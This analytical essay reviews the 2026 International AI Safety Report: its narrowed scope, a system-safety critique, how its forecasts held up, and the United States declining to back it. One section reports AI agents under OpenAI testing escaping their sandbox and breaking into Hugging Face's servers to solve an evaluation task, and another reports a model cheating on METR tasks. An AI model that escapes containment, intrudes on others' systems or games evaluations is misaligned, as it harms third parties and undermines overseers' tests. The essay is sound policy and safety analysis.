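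In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the new scope is narrower and list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition covered. The list omits market concentration and the research divide, whose chapters were also dropped.

The 2026 Report kept the half of the market chapter about shared technical faults, and warns that a flaw in one popular model could spread to hospitals, banks and schools at the same time. It no longer treats the economic half, about a few companies' control of the market, as a separate subject. It reduced the research divide to a chart, which shows that the United States produced 64.5% of notable models in 2024 and China 24.2%, and it uses these figures to explain why so many products depend on the same few models. The 2025 Report had treated the divide as a risk in itself, because poorer countries might come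 to depend on technology they had no part in developing.

Coverage of the environment changed in a similar way. The 2026 Report includes many figures on electricity, including a forecast that AI will use 7.4% of the American supply by the end of 2030, but it uses them to assess whether developers can keep building larger models. Greenhouse gas emissions, which had a chapter in 2025, are no longer a topic.

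### Two readings of the Bletchley mandate

Besides the consultation and the wish to complement the UN Scientific Panel, Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because they thought a rigorous review was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest. Bengio's foreword gives no details of the consultation, so outsiders can't tell who asked for the change or whether anyone objected.

The argument from uncertainty is good for biological weapons and loss of control, where the evidence is thin and a mistake could be disastrous. But the team did not apply it consistently. It defined "emerging risks" as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, yet kept sexual deepfakes, which people can make with cheap, widely available tools. Market concentration is more closely connected to the frontier, since few companies can afford a training run that costs $500 million. It is also uncertain,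 because nobody knows whether cheaper methods such as distillation will let smaller developers compete.

The 2026 Report dropped these subjects to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's panel. But the General Assembly had established that panel only the previous August, so no one could yet know how well it would cover them.

The Bletchley Declaration supports both a narrow and a broad reading of the report's mandate. Bengio and colleagues support the narrow reading by quoting the Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", which the Declaration connects with misuse, control and cybersecurity. Britain's announcement of the report had also asked for a narrowly defined scope. The Declaration supports the broad reading by recognizing AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio had wanted a broader report in 2024.

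The narrow reading fits the commission better. The announcement of the report specifically set its task, while the Declaration is a general political text. None of the six missing subjects is among the frontier dangers that governments singled out. The team also kept the risks least welcome at a summit about AI's benefits, including weapons and human extinction, which a sponsor who wanted a comfortable report would have removed first.

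Emissions and corporate power are awkward subjects for governments competing to attract data centres. There is no evidence that this influenced the choice of what to leave out, but a full list of the missing chapters and an account of the consultation would have made that influence easier to rule out.

The 2026 edition has one small lapse in policy neutrality. It states in the section on open-weight models that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". Few experts would object, and the advice is for companies rather than governments, but it is still a recommendation in a report meant to describe the options.

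### The system-safety critique

Another criticism of the Report's scope is that it treats safety too narrowly. A week after the 2025 Report came out, Dobbe (2025) argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that its experts had looked for safety mainly in AI models, when it depends on everything around them. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with hazards in complex systems such as aircraft. Its practitioners study machines together with the people who operate them, the managers who set the deadlines and the rules they all follow.

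The 2025 glossary defined a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. Dobbe objected that this leaves out the user and the organization. A hospital might prevent accidents by training its staff, changing its procedures or banning AI for certain decisions, but none of these changes the "system" as the glossary defines it. The glossary also defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

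Dobbe's central argument is that making a model more reliable is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended, which engineers can test in isolation, but safety depends on what happens when the component is in use. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and do great harm to a minority that a government wants to persecute. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots receive updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

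This affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. The 2025 Report described malfunctions as causing harm that users did not intend. Dobbe pointed out that once developers know how their products tend to fail, they can foresee the harm even if users can't. Focusing on users' intentions could shift the blame to people who couldn't realistically have spotted the fault.

Dobbe called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Steel and concrete limit what an engineer can build, but software has no such limits, so developers keep adding functions and patching the problems that result. The worst accidents happen when nobody understands what the software should and must not do. A general-purpose model is an extreme case because its developers do not know where people will use it. Dobbe suggested simpler, specialized systems for many safety-critical jobs.

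The critique is convincing for hospitals, banks and public offices, where an institution decides how to use the technology and can redesign the work around it. It is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because someone who downloads an open-weight model to help make a weapon chooses the surrounding system, and safety engineers cannot redesign it. The model's capabilities matter a great deal in that case, so it makes sense to test the model itself. The facial recognition example also fits the category of malicious use, which the 2025 Report treated separately from reliability.

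Dobbe acknowledged that the 2025 Report recognized the need for system safety, though its executive summary omitted the idea. Dobbe's brief was a quick response ahead of the Paris summit and did not claim to be comprehensive.

### Does societal resilience answer the critique?

The 2026 team knew of these arguments. Dobbe was an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, a core writer, had written a 2024 paper with Dobbe on analysing hazards in AI systems. Rismani was not a writer of the 2025 Report.

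Some of the changes go in the direction Dobbe wanted. The new glossary defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, instead of one that avoids harmful outputs. The chapter on "technical approaches to risk management" is now called "Risk management", and it discusses company leadership, incentives and whistleblower protection. The account of loss of control considers where people deploy a system as well as what the system can do. But system safety analysis itself gets only a short entry in a table of 14 methods for assessing risk.

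The section on societal resilience comes closest to Dobbe's position. Bengio and colleagues write that risks come from a model's interactions with people, organizations and other technologies, as well as from the model itself. Their example is Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were late because damage to roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

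The 2026 report defines resilience as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A company might resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb the damage by isolating infected computers, recover by restoring offline backups, and adapt by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it. Some of these measures have a long record in cybersecurity. For most of the others, the report found little evidence that they work against harms from AI.

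Dobbe objected to treating people and institutions as an addition to a technical solution, which the resilience section largely does. It presents society as another layer of defence for when the technical safeguards fail. A system-safety engineer would instead start with the hospital or the power grid, decide what must not happen there, and work back to what the AI model should be allowed to do.

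Because the report covers the layers in separate chapters, it does not work out what the findings in one chapter mean for the defences in another, which is the kind of interaction system safety is supposed to catch. The resilience section lists human oversight as a way to maintain critical functions when AI fails, but the chapter on autonomy describes people who accept an AI system's mistakes because correcting them takes effort. The resilience section also lists media literacy as a defence against manipulation, but according to the chapter on manipulation, there is limited evidence that such education helps, and people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive.

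The narrower scope makes Dobbe's complaint more serious in some respects. Bias and privacy depend heavily on how institutions use AI. A bank can unfairly turn down loan applicants with a model that works as its developer intended, and the 2026 Report no longer has a chapter that would cover this. The new chapter on autonomy partly makes up for the gap, since it covers interactions between people and machines.

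Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have limited reasons to invest in society's resilience, because they bear only part of the harm they might cause. The UK AI Security Institute had set aside up to £4 million for research on protecting society, and a joint fund of Microsoft and OpenAI had $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but for a range of causes that included resilience. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project alone involved pledges of $500 billion for data centres. If most of the money for resilience comes from AI companies and their foundations, they will have a large say in which dangers from their products society prepares for.

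## How well have the report's assessments held up?

The International AI Safety Report has been more reliable about how AI fails and how attackers use it than about how fast AI improves. Several statements in the 2026 Report were out of date within months, although most of them were accurate when Bengio's team stopped collecting evidence. Statements about what AI could not yet do held up least well.

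The table compares six statements from the 2026 Report with the evidence available in December 2026. The measurements of software tasks come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The 2026 Report also used METR's research. Most of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

| Statement in the 2026 Report | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
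| Agents complete software tasks of about half an hour with 80% success, and of just over two hours with 50% | The best models complete tasks of about a working week, probably with 50% success | Accurate, then out of date |
| On current trends, agents will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030, with 80% success | Reached at 50% success; unclear at 80% | Too cautious |
| AI wins Olympiad gold medals but cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | First half right; second half doubtful when written and wrong since |
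| Attackers use AI in real operations, mainly to speed up known methods | The NCSC reports a marked rise in such attacks, but no new kinds of weakness | Right |
| Nobody has reported an AI system carrying out a whole real attack by itself | Agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July | Accurate, then out of date |
| Existing systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control, and experts disagree about its likelihood | No known case meets the Report's definition, but the OpenAI agents escaped their test environment | Still stands, with less margin |

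### Software tasks

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled professionals, then estimates the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. The figures Bengio and colleagues gave for the best agents match METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) recorded those results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

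According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, so the evidence was six months old when the 2026 Report came out. METR added a newer OpenAI model in November, just before the Report's cut-off, and Claude Opus 4.5 in December, just after it. Seventeen days after the Report's publication, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a first time-horizon estimate of 14.5 hours at 50% success and about an hour at 80%.

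Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline measure uses a 50% success rate, so the earlier figure to compare is two hours, not half an hour. If a working week is 40 hours, that is about a 17-fold increase in 15 months.

The exact length of the tasks that models can complete is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the figures for how long each task takes a human. These errors could put the lengths off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The rate of growth is therefore better established than the claim that models can do a week's work.

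Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from under 10 minutes to half an hour, one of the 2026 Report's key developments, is less impressive because it fell within this easy range. Most of the growth since then has been above 30 minutes, where difficulty increases steadily with length.

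### The forecast for 2030

The 2026 Report's projection assumed that task length would keep doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes to about ten hours by November 2026. Faisal puts the actual doubling time at 3.6 months.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), who estimated the seven-month doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had already noted in their abstract that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Bengio and colleagues used the average for the past six years and did not mention the possible acceleration alongside their projection. A task length of half an hour grows to 24 hours, or three working days, in a little over three years if it doubles every seven months, but in less than two years if it doubles every four.

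However, the projection was for 80% success, and performance at that level has not always improved as quickly as performance at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks about six times as long as GPT-5 at 50% success, but only two and a half times as long at 80%. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models can complete multi-day tasks 80% of the time. More than three years remain until 2030, and models will probably reach that level well before then.

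This was a conditional projection, and the OECD's scenarios in the same chapter allowed for much faster progress. The 2026 Report's range of possibilities has held up, but a reader who planned around its central trend would have expected the changes later than they came.

### Judgements that were wrong when made

Bengio and colleagues were right about the gold medals. But a table in the same section lists tasks that "most experts agree" AI cannot perform, including mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

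The claim was already doubtful in February 2026. Shortly after the table, the report describes AI systems that had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs, which is hard to do without some novel insight. These discoveries count against the claim even if such advances often depended more on how people combined models with other software than on the models' raw power, because the table is about what general-purpose AI systems can do, and a system includes that software.

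The mistake about the DARPA competition is clearer. The summary of the chapter on cyberattacks credits one system with the finalists' combined result of 77% and states that this put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The competitors in DARPA's final all used AI systems to find the flaws, so the writers seem to have merged two competitions.

Few of the Report's misses are of this kind. The DARPA mistake overstated what one AI system could do, while the table understated AI's abilities, so the errors do not suggest a consistent bias towards alarm or reassurance.

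### Cyberattacks

The 2026 Report's account of how attackers use AI has held up well. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI, but thought it had mainly sped up or scaled up existing methods.

The NCSC's statement of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), supports both points. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using software built for security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, which made them faster, more thorough and more persistent. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also fairly easy to detect, although future tools might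 be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

The 2026 Report left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, has since warned that attackers will probably gain more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. His warning is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, so the Report was not wrong to leave the question open. Still, the warning gives a hospital or a small company a clearer reason to act.

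The chapter's evidence that agents could not reliably carry out long attacks went out of date much faster. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The test was not an attack on a real organization, but it required much more of the models than the isolated exercises behind most of the 2026 Report's evidence.

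### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies had reviewed drafts of the 2026 Report. The UN Scientific Panel later published a brief on the incident.

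OpenAI had given the agents a problem to solve in a closed test environment. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the models used a lot of computing power to reach the internet "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". They then targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find something useful there. OpenAI staff later traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model on tasks that should have been impossible under the test's restrictions.

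The agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical review thought the agent was exploring what it could do and wasn't trying to break things. It ran potentially destructive commands only in a mode that simulates their effects.

The incident made one of the 2026 Report's statements out of date, because AI agents had broken into a real company's systems without a person choosing the target. But the incident differs from the crimes the NCSC describes. Nobody wanted the attack to happen, and few criminals have as much computing power as OpenAI.

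### How close was this to loss of control?

The incident does not meet the 2026 Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. There is no sign that the agents remained outside human control. But the incident did involve a limited form of all three of the Report's conditions for loss of control. The agents were capable enough to get out and break in, they acted against their developer's intentions, and their environment gave them an opportunity.

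This supports Bengio and colleagues' analysis of the risk. They had also warned about "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a test, and the agents' behaviour looks like an extreme example. But in the laboratory experiments they reviewed, the models had usually failed. The agents at OpenAI also failed in most of what they tried, but they still got in. A high failure rate is much less reassuring when a system can make thousands of attempts.

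The incident also exposed a weakness in one of the 2026 Report's suggested precautions. To make agents more reliable, the Report suggested trying them out in a "sandbox", a closed environment for testing software, before using them more widely, but this only works if the agents can't get out of the sandbox.

One breach is not enough to establish how likely a catastrophe is. Experts who doubt that loss of control will happen have argued mainly that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The breach is mostly evidence against the first argument. The second is harder to judge, because Hugging Face made the breach public within a week, but only after the agents had entered its servers. The 2026 Report's conclusion that existing systems could not cause a loss of control still seems right, but the evidence for it is now weaker.

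### Warnings that proved right

The 2026 Report warned that test results were becoming harder to trust, and METR soon had trouble producing a reliable figure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its test tasks. The model could complete tasks of about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these results robust.

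METR was also running out of difficult tasks, since only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR (2026) had acknowledged the problem on 29 January, five days before the 2026 Report came out, when it released a larger set that still contained relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. It has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

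AI's abilities have also remained uneven. METR (2026) noted in January that models could handle mathematics tasks about as long as their software tasks, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to see and use a computer screen. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both full editions of the Report, was not surprised that models fell short on such open-ended work.

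These results limit what can be concluded from the working-week figure. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but rewarding good judgement about which research to pursue is much harder. The test tasks are also tidier than real projects, as the 2026 Report warned, which is still a good reason not to equate a week-long test task with a week of someone's job.

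### Does a review of published research have to lag?

Some delay is unavoidable, because researchers have to test a model and publish the results before Bengio's team can review them, and the team then needs time for writing, comments and editing. The figures for GPT-5 were 16 months old by December 2026. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 22-fold in that time.

Part of the delay comes from secrecy, which writing the report faster would not fix. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research mixed, relying partly on a comparison of agents and people that the 2025 Report had already used. Nine months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a much clearer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.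 On an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

The change therefore seems to have begun while the 2026 Report was being written, but outsiders could not have measured it. Even in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tom Davidson, one of the 2026 Report's writers, acknowledged in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized. If a specialist on the writing team did not know this, quicker reviews would hardly have helped.

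Government agencies that receive incident reports directly also need time. On 3 November, Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in flaws that companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September.

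Waiting sometimes makes a review more reliable. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, and anyone who quickly published the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol could have been wrong by a factor of more than 20. The 2026 Report's caution about new kinds of cyberattack also looks sensible given the NCSC's findings. But a slow process doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the mistake about the DARPA competition appeared in a Key Update and remained after a much larger review.

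The delay matters more for statements about what AI cannot do than for statements about what it can do. If AI can win a gold medal in mathematics, it will still be able to do so next year, but a statement that it cannot do something may be wrong within months and might lead a government to wait. Bengio and colleagues call their review a "static snapshot", but their table of things AI cannot do gives no date for the evidence and no indication of how long each limit might last. Countries with an agency like the NCSC can get newer information elsewhere, so an outdated reassurance could do more harm in countries without one.

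The need for careful review mostly justifies the months between measurement and publication. The ten months without an update afterwards are harder to justify, because the team had already shown that it could respond faster. In January 2025, Bengio needed only two pages and a few weeks to tell readers that o3 had made parts of the text out of date. The team could have published a similar note in July 2026 to report that AI agents had broken into a real company's servers without anyone asking them to.

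## Which governments still back the report, and why is the United States missing?

Of the 30 countries that backed the 2025 Report, 29 also backed the 2026 Report, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The exception was the United States, which commented on drafts of the new edition but declined to back the final version and has not publicly explained why.

### The panel lists

The 2025 Report gives every panel member's name, country and employer. The 2026 Report lists only the countries and organizations, and refers readers to a website for the names. However, the members also appear as authors in the record that Bengio and colleagues filed with a research archive three weeks after publication. The record names 32 members, which matches the 29 countries and three organizations, and the last known American nominee is not among them.

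Twenty-three of the 29 countries kept the nominee they had in January 2025. Australia, France, Ireland, Kenya, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates changed theirs. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee who objected to the Interim Report, has left the panel, but Ireland is still represented on it.

The official wording makes the American departure easy to miss. The 2025 Report had the backing of "30 countries" and the three organizations. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only because it adds the two groups together. The launch press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), used nearly the same phrase. Three days later, the summary by Bengio and colleagues on the Chair's website gave the number of countries as 29. IISD, a sustainable development institute, said the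 panel came from the countries that took part in the Bletchley summit, but its list left out the United States, which had taken part.

| Date | Document | Countries | American nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | First panel list | 30 | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce |
| 29 January 2025 | 2025 Report | 30 | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce |
| 4 July 2025 | Updated panel list | 30, with two seats vacant | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
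| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | 30 | No members named |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | 30 | No members named |
| 3 February 2026 | 2026 Report | 29 | None |

### When the American seat fell vacant

The first American nominee, Saif Khan, advised the Secretary of Commerce on critical and emerging technologies, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The 2025 Report still listed him when it was published nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. The Biden administration therefore made the decision to back that edition.

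The Trump administration stayed involved at first. The UK government's list of the panel advising Bengio, updated on 4 July 2025, names Abby Warren, the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology. Trump's officials probably chose her, since Khan had been the nominee until January. The list contains at least one mistake, giving South Korea's nominee the job title of Nigeria's, but a copying error is unlikely to have produced a new American name with a plausible title of her own.

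The First and Second Key Updates both still referred to 30 countries. This is weak evidence that the United States was on the panel in late November, because the team may have reused the wording from January. Bengio's account of the decision also suggests that the United States left late. He said it had commented on earlier versions of the 2026 Report, and the writers' contract for that edition only began in June 2025.

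The United States last appeared by name in July 2025 and was missing by 3 February 2026. It most likely made its decision late in that period, after seeing a draft.

### What is known about the decision

Bengio confirmed on the day of publication that the United States had given feedback but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which had supplied both American nominees, did not respond to a journalist's request for comment. Neither side has published the American feedback.

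The Report has no page of government signatures, so declining to "sign" it presumably meant that the United States did not want to be listed as a backer. Backers do not have to agree with every finding, so the United States could probably have stayed on the panel and disagreed with the text in public, as Ireland's nominee had done in 2024.

Some commentators thought the motive was obvious. The opinion piece *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026) argued that the administration wanted no constraints on American AI companies and was avoiding accountability. It cites the administration's other actions, such as its order against state AI laws, but offers no evidence about this decision. Bengio did not give a reason. There are three main possible reasons, and more than one could have applied.

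### An objection to the text

The sequence of events is consistent with the United States objecting to the report's content. It took part, read at least one draft, commented on it and then withdrew its name. If it had simply wanted nothing to do with the project, it could have declined to read the drafts.

Nobody has identified a passage in the 2026 Report that the Trump administration disliked. In one respect the new edition should have suited the administration better, because it dropped the 2025 Report's chapter on bias in AI systems. That chapter would have been an obvious target. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. As quoted by equitablefutures, the order includes the claim that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might compel AI systems to "produce false results".

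Much of what remained was about dangers the American government studies itself. The Commerce Department has a centre for testing advanced AI, whose work covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration might still have objected to the treatment of loss of control, the description of other countries' regulations, or the overall message that safeguards were insufficient, but there is no way to tell without the comments.

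### A retreat from international bodies

There is much more evidence that the United States was pulling out of international institutions generally. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), Trump directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies and cut funding for others. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan opposed AI governance frameworks from international bodies. The White House did not want to give such bodies authority over standards that rivals like China and Russia could help shape.

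American officials then applied this policy at the UN, where the United States opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives" at a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That month, participants from AI safety institutes in Canada, China and Singapore spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held during the General Assembly to discuss "red lines" for AI, but no American official did, as Axios (2025) reported.

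Nine days after the 2026 Report was published, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel. The United States had requested the recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointments, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. None of the 29 countries behind the 2026 Report voted against the UN's panel.

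A government could oppose global governance of AI and still want a good summary of the evidence, since the Report does not govern anything. But the administration's retreat already included scientific reviews, as Trump had ordered the United States to leave the IPCC the month before the 2026 Report came out.

General hostility to international bodies does not easily explain the timing. The Trump administration had an official on the panel in July 2025, and it probably sent its comments after publishing the Action Plan, so this hostility did not stop it from taking part then. Either the policy hardened around the turn of the year, which the order on the IPCC would suggest, or something in the draft affected its decision.

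### A shortage of staff

The third possibility is that nobody was available to fill the American seat. Khan had left the panel by July 2025, and Warren's name does not appear in connection with the 2026 edition. The Commerce Department was also reorganizing its AI work. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

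This is the weakest of the three explanations. Somebody in the American government had time to read a draft and comment on it, and Bengio described a refusal rather than a vacancy. The department also sent an under secretary, William Kimmitt, to the summit in New Delhi later in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Other governments filled their vacancies. Australia and the Philippines were both waiting to nominate a new member in July 2025, and both were back by February.

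In November 2026, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the American testing centre had no head. This was nine months after the decision, so the vacancy cannot explain it.

The public evidence best supports the explanation that the United States didn't back the report because it was retreating from international projects in general, though that evidence is about American policy as a whole rather than this decision. The retreat also makes it more plausible that American officials objected to the text, because officials already wary of international projects would have needed less reason to refuse.

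### No return by December 2026

The American government has become more involved in frontier AI since then, but it has mostly acted unilaterally. At the end of June 2026, the Commerce Department lifted restrictions it had placed on two of Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety efforts. A Brookings briefing (2026) the following month described federal policy as voluntary and focused on security.

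In the autumn, the White House formed closer ties with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Euronews reported critics' fears that the White House might soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. According to the headline of its Spanish edition, the centre no longer published reports. If that is true, less American government evidence will be available for the next edition, whether or not the United States rejoins.

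The administration has also been willing to discuss AI with other governments, including China's. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to meet the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, for negotiations on AI, trade and rare earth minerals, according to International Business Times' *U.S. And China Keep Racing To AI Dominance* (2026). A State Department official told an audience in June that coordinating on "real-world harms" had value, Nextgov reported. The Report covers many such harms, so a U.S. return would not contradict American policy as this official described it.

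There is no public sign that the United States has nominated a new panel member. No edition has come out since February, so the United States could not have appeared in another one. The administration has often changed course on frontier AI, so the country's absence from one edition does not reliably predict what it will do about the next.

### The governments that stayed

Britain, which sponsors the project, dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute four months before the United States did the same, but it later paid for another edition. Such a name change therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a government will support the Report.

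The ministers' forewords may have become slightly less enthusiastic. In the 2025 Report, Peter Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote that they were excited to continue an "unprecedented and essential project". Kanishka Narayan's foreword to the 2026 edition calls the Report an essential tool and commits Britain to international partnerships and scientific collaboration in general, but does not promise a third edition. Ministers write forewords to celebrate a publication, so the difference may mean nothing, but the 2025 foreword was clearer about the project's future.

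India's support was unusually visible because Ashwini Vaishnaw, a cabinet minister, wrote his own foreword. He called safety and security "critical priorities", said the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were immature, and singled out tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments like those in frontier safety frameworks. He also tied AI safety to inclusion and asked that India and the Global South have fair access to computing power and data.

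France had also co-signed a foreword just before it hosted a summit, so providing one seems to be part of the host's role. But Vaishnaw endorsed some of the Report's more demanding material in his, when he could have written only about access and growth. India also kept the same panel member, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, in both full editions.

China has kept Yi Zeng on the panel since at least the 2025 Report. Two Tsinghua University researchers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were Senior Advisers to both full editions, though they did not represent the government. The state-owned newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 edition respectfully, quoting Bengio and Clare and explaining that the Report made no policy recommendations. This coverage suggests that the authorities were at least comfortable with the Report, but it is not a government statement. China's nominee is also an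 academic, so the country can appear among the backers without any official endorsing the text.

Without the United States, China is the only one of the two leading AI powers behind the Report. China has only one of the 32 panel members, and the United States had sat on the same panel under the same rules since February 2024. Both facts weaken the case an American official might make for staying away because of Chinese influence on international bodies.

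The EU has the largest presence, with seven of the 32 seats. Six member states (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) hold one each, and the EU's own nominee, Juha Heikkilä, holds the seventh. Heikkilä advises the European AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The office needs this kind of evidence for its daily work, which is probably a stronger reason for the EU to stay than diplomatic goodwill.

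Some of the smaller backers have done more than endorse the Report. The Australian government has a web page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, which names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. The page summarizes the scenarios for AI's progress and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management practices, a kind of conclusion the Report leaves to governments.

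### How much the American absence matters

Arguably, the absence is mainly symbolic. The United States did not fund the Report, and its government had no control over the text. Nine of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition and seven of its 24 Senior Advisers still came from American universities. Several leading American developers reviewed the draft, and OpenAI joined them in the same edition that lacked the US government's backing. The writers also received the government's comments before it withdrew.

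The quality of the 2026 Report therefore probably suffered very little. Bengio was more concerned about agreement than content, saying that when it comes to understanding AI, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". In February 2024, when the UK government announced the panel, he had promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand" in the writing. The United States did contribute, in a sense, but did not want to be named as a backer.

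Members of the panel that advises Bengio are supposed to share and promote the Report's findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's description. No American official now has that job. This matters more than it would in most countries because the leading developers are American, and the department that used to supply the nominee restricted two of Anthropic's models in 2026 and then released them. An official in that department with a duty to follow the Report could have brought its evidence into decisions about specific frontier models. It is not publicly known whether Khan or Warren ever did so.

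The companies' participation doesn't make up for the American government's absence, because companies decide for themselves what to disclose. The government can demand information they would rather keep private, and share some of it with other governments. The Report has probably lost more from lacking a government that could obtain such information than from lacking American endorsement, though there is little evidence that the United States supplied much of it while on the panel.

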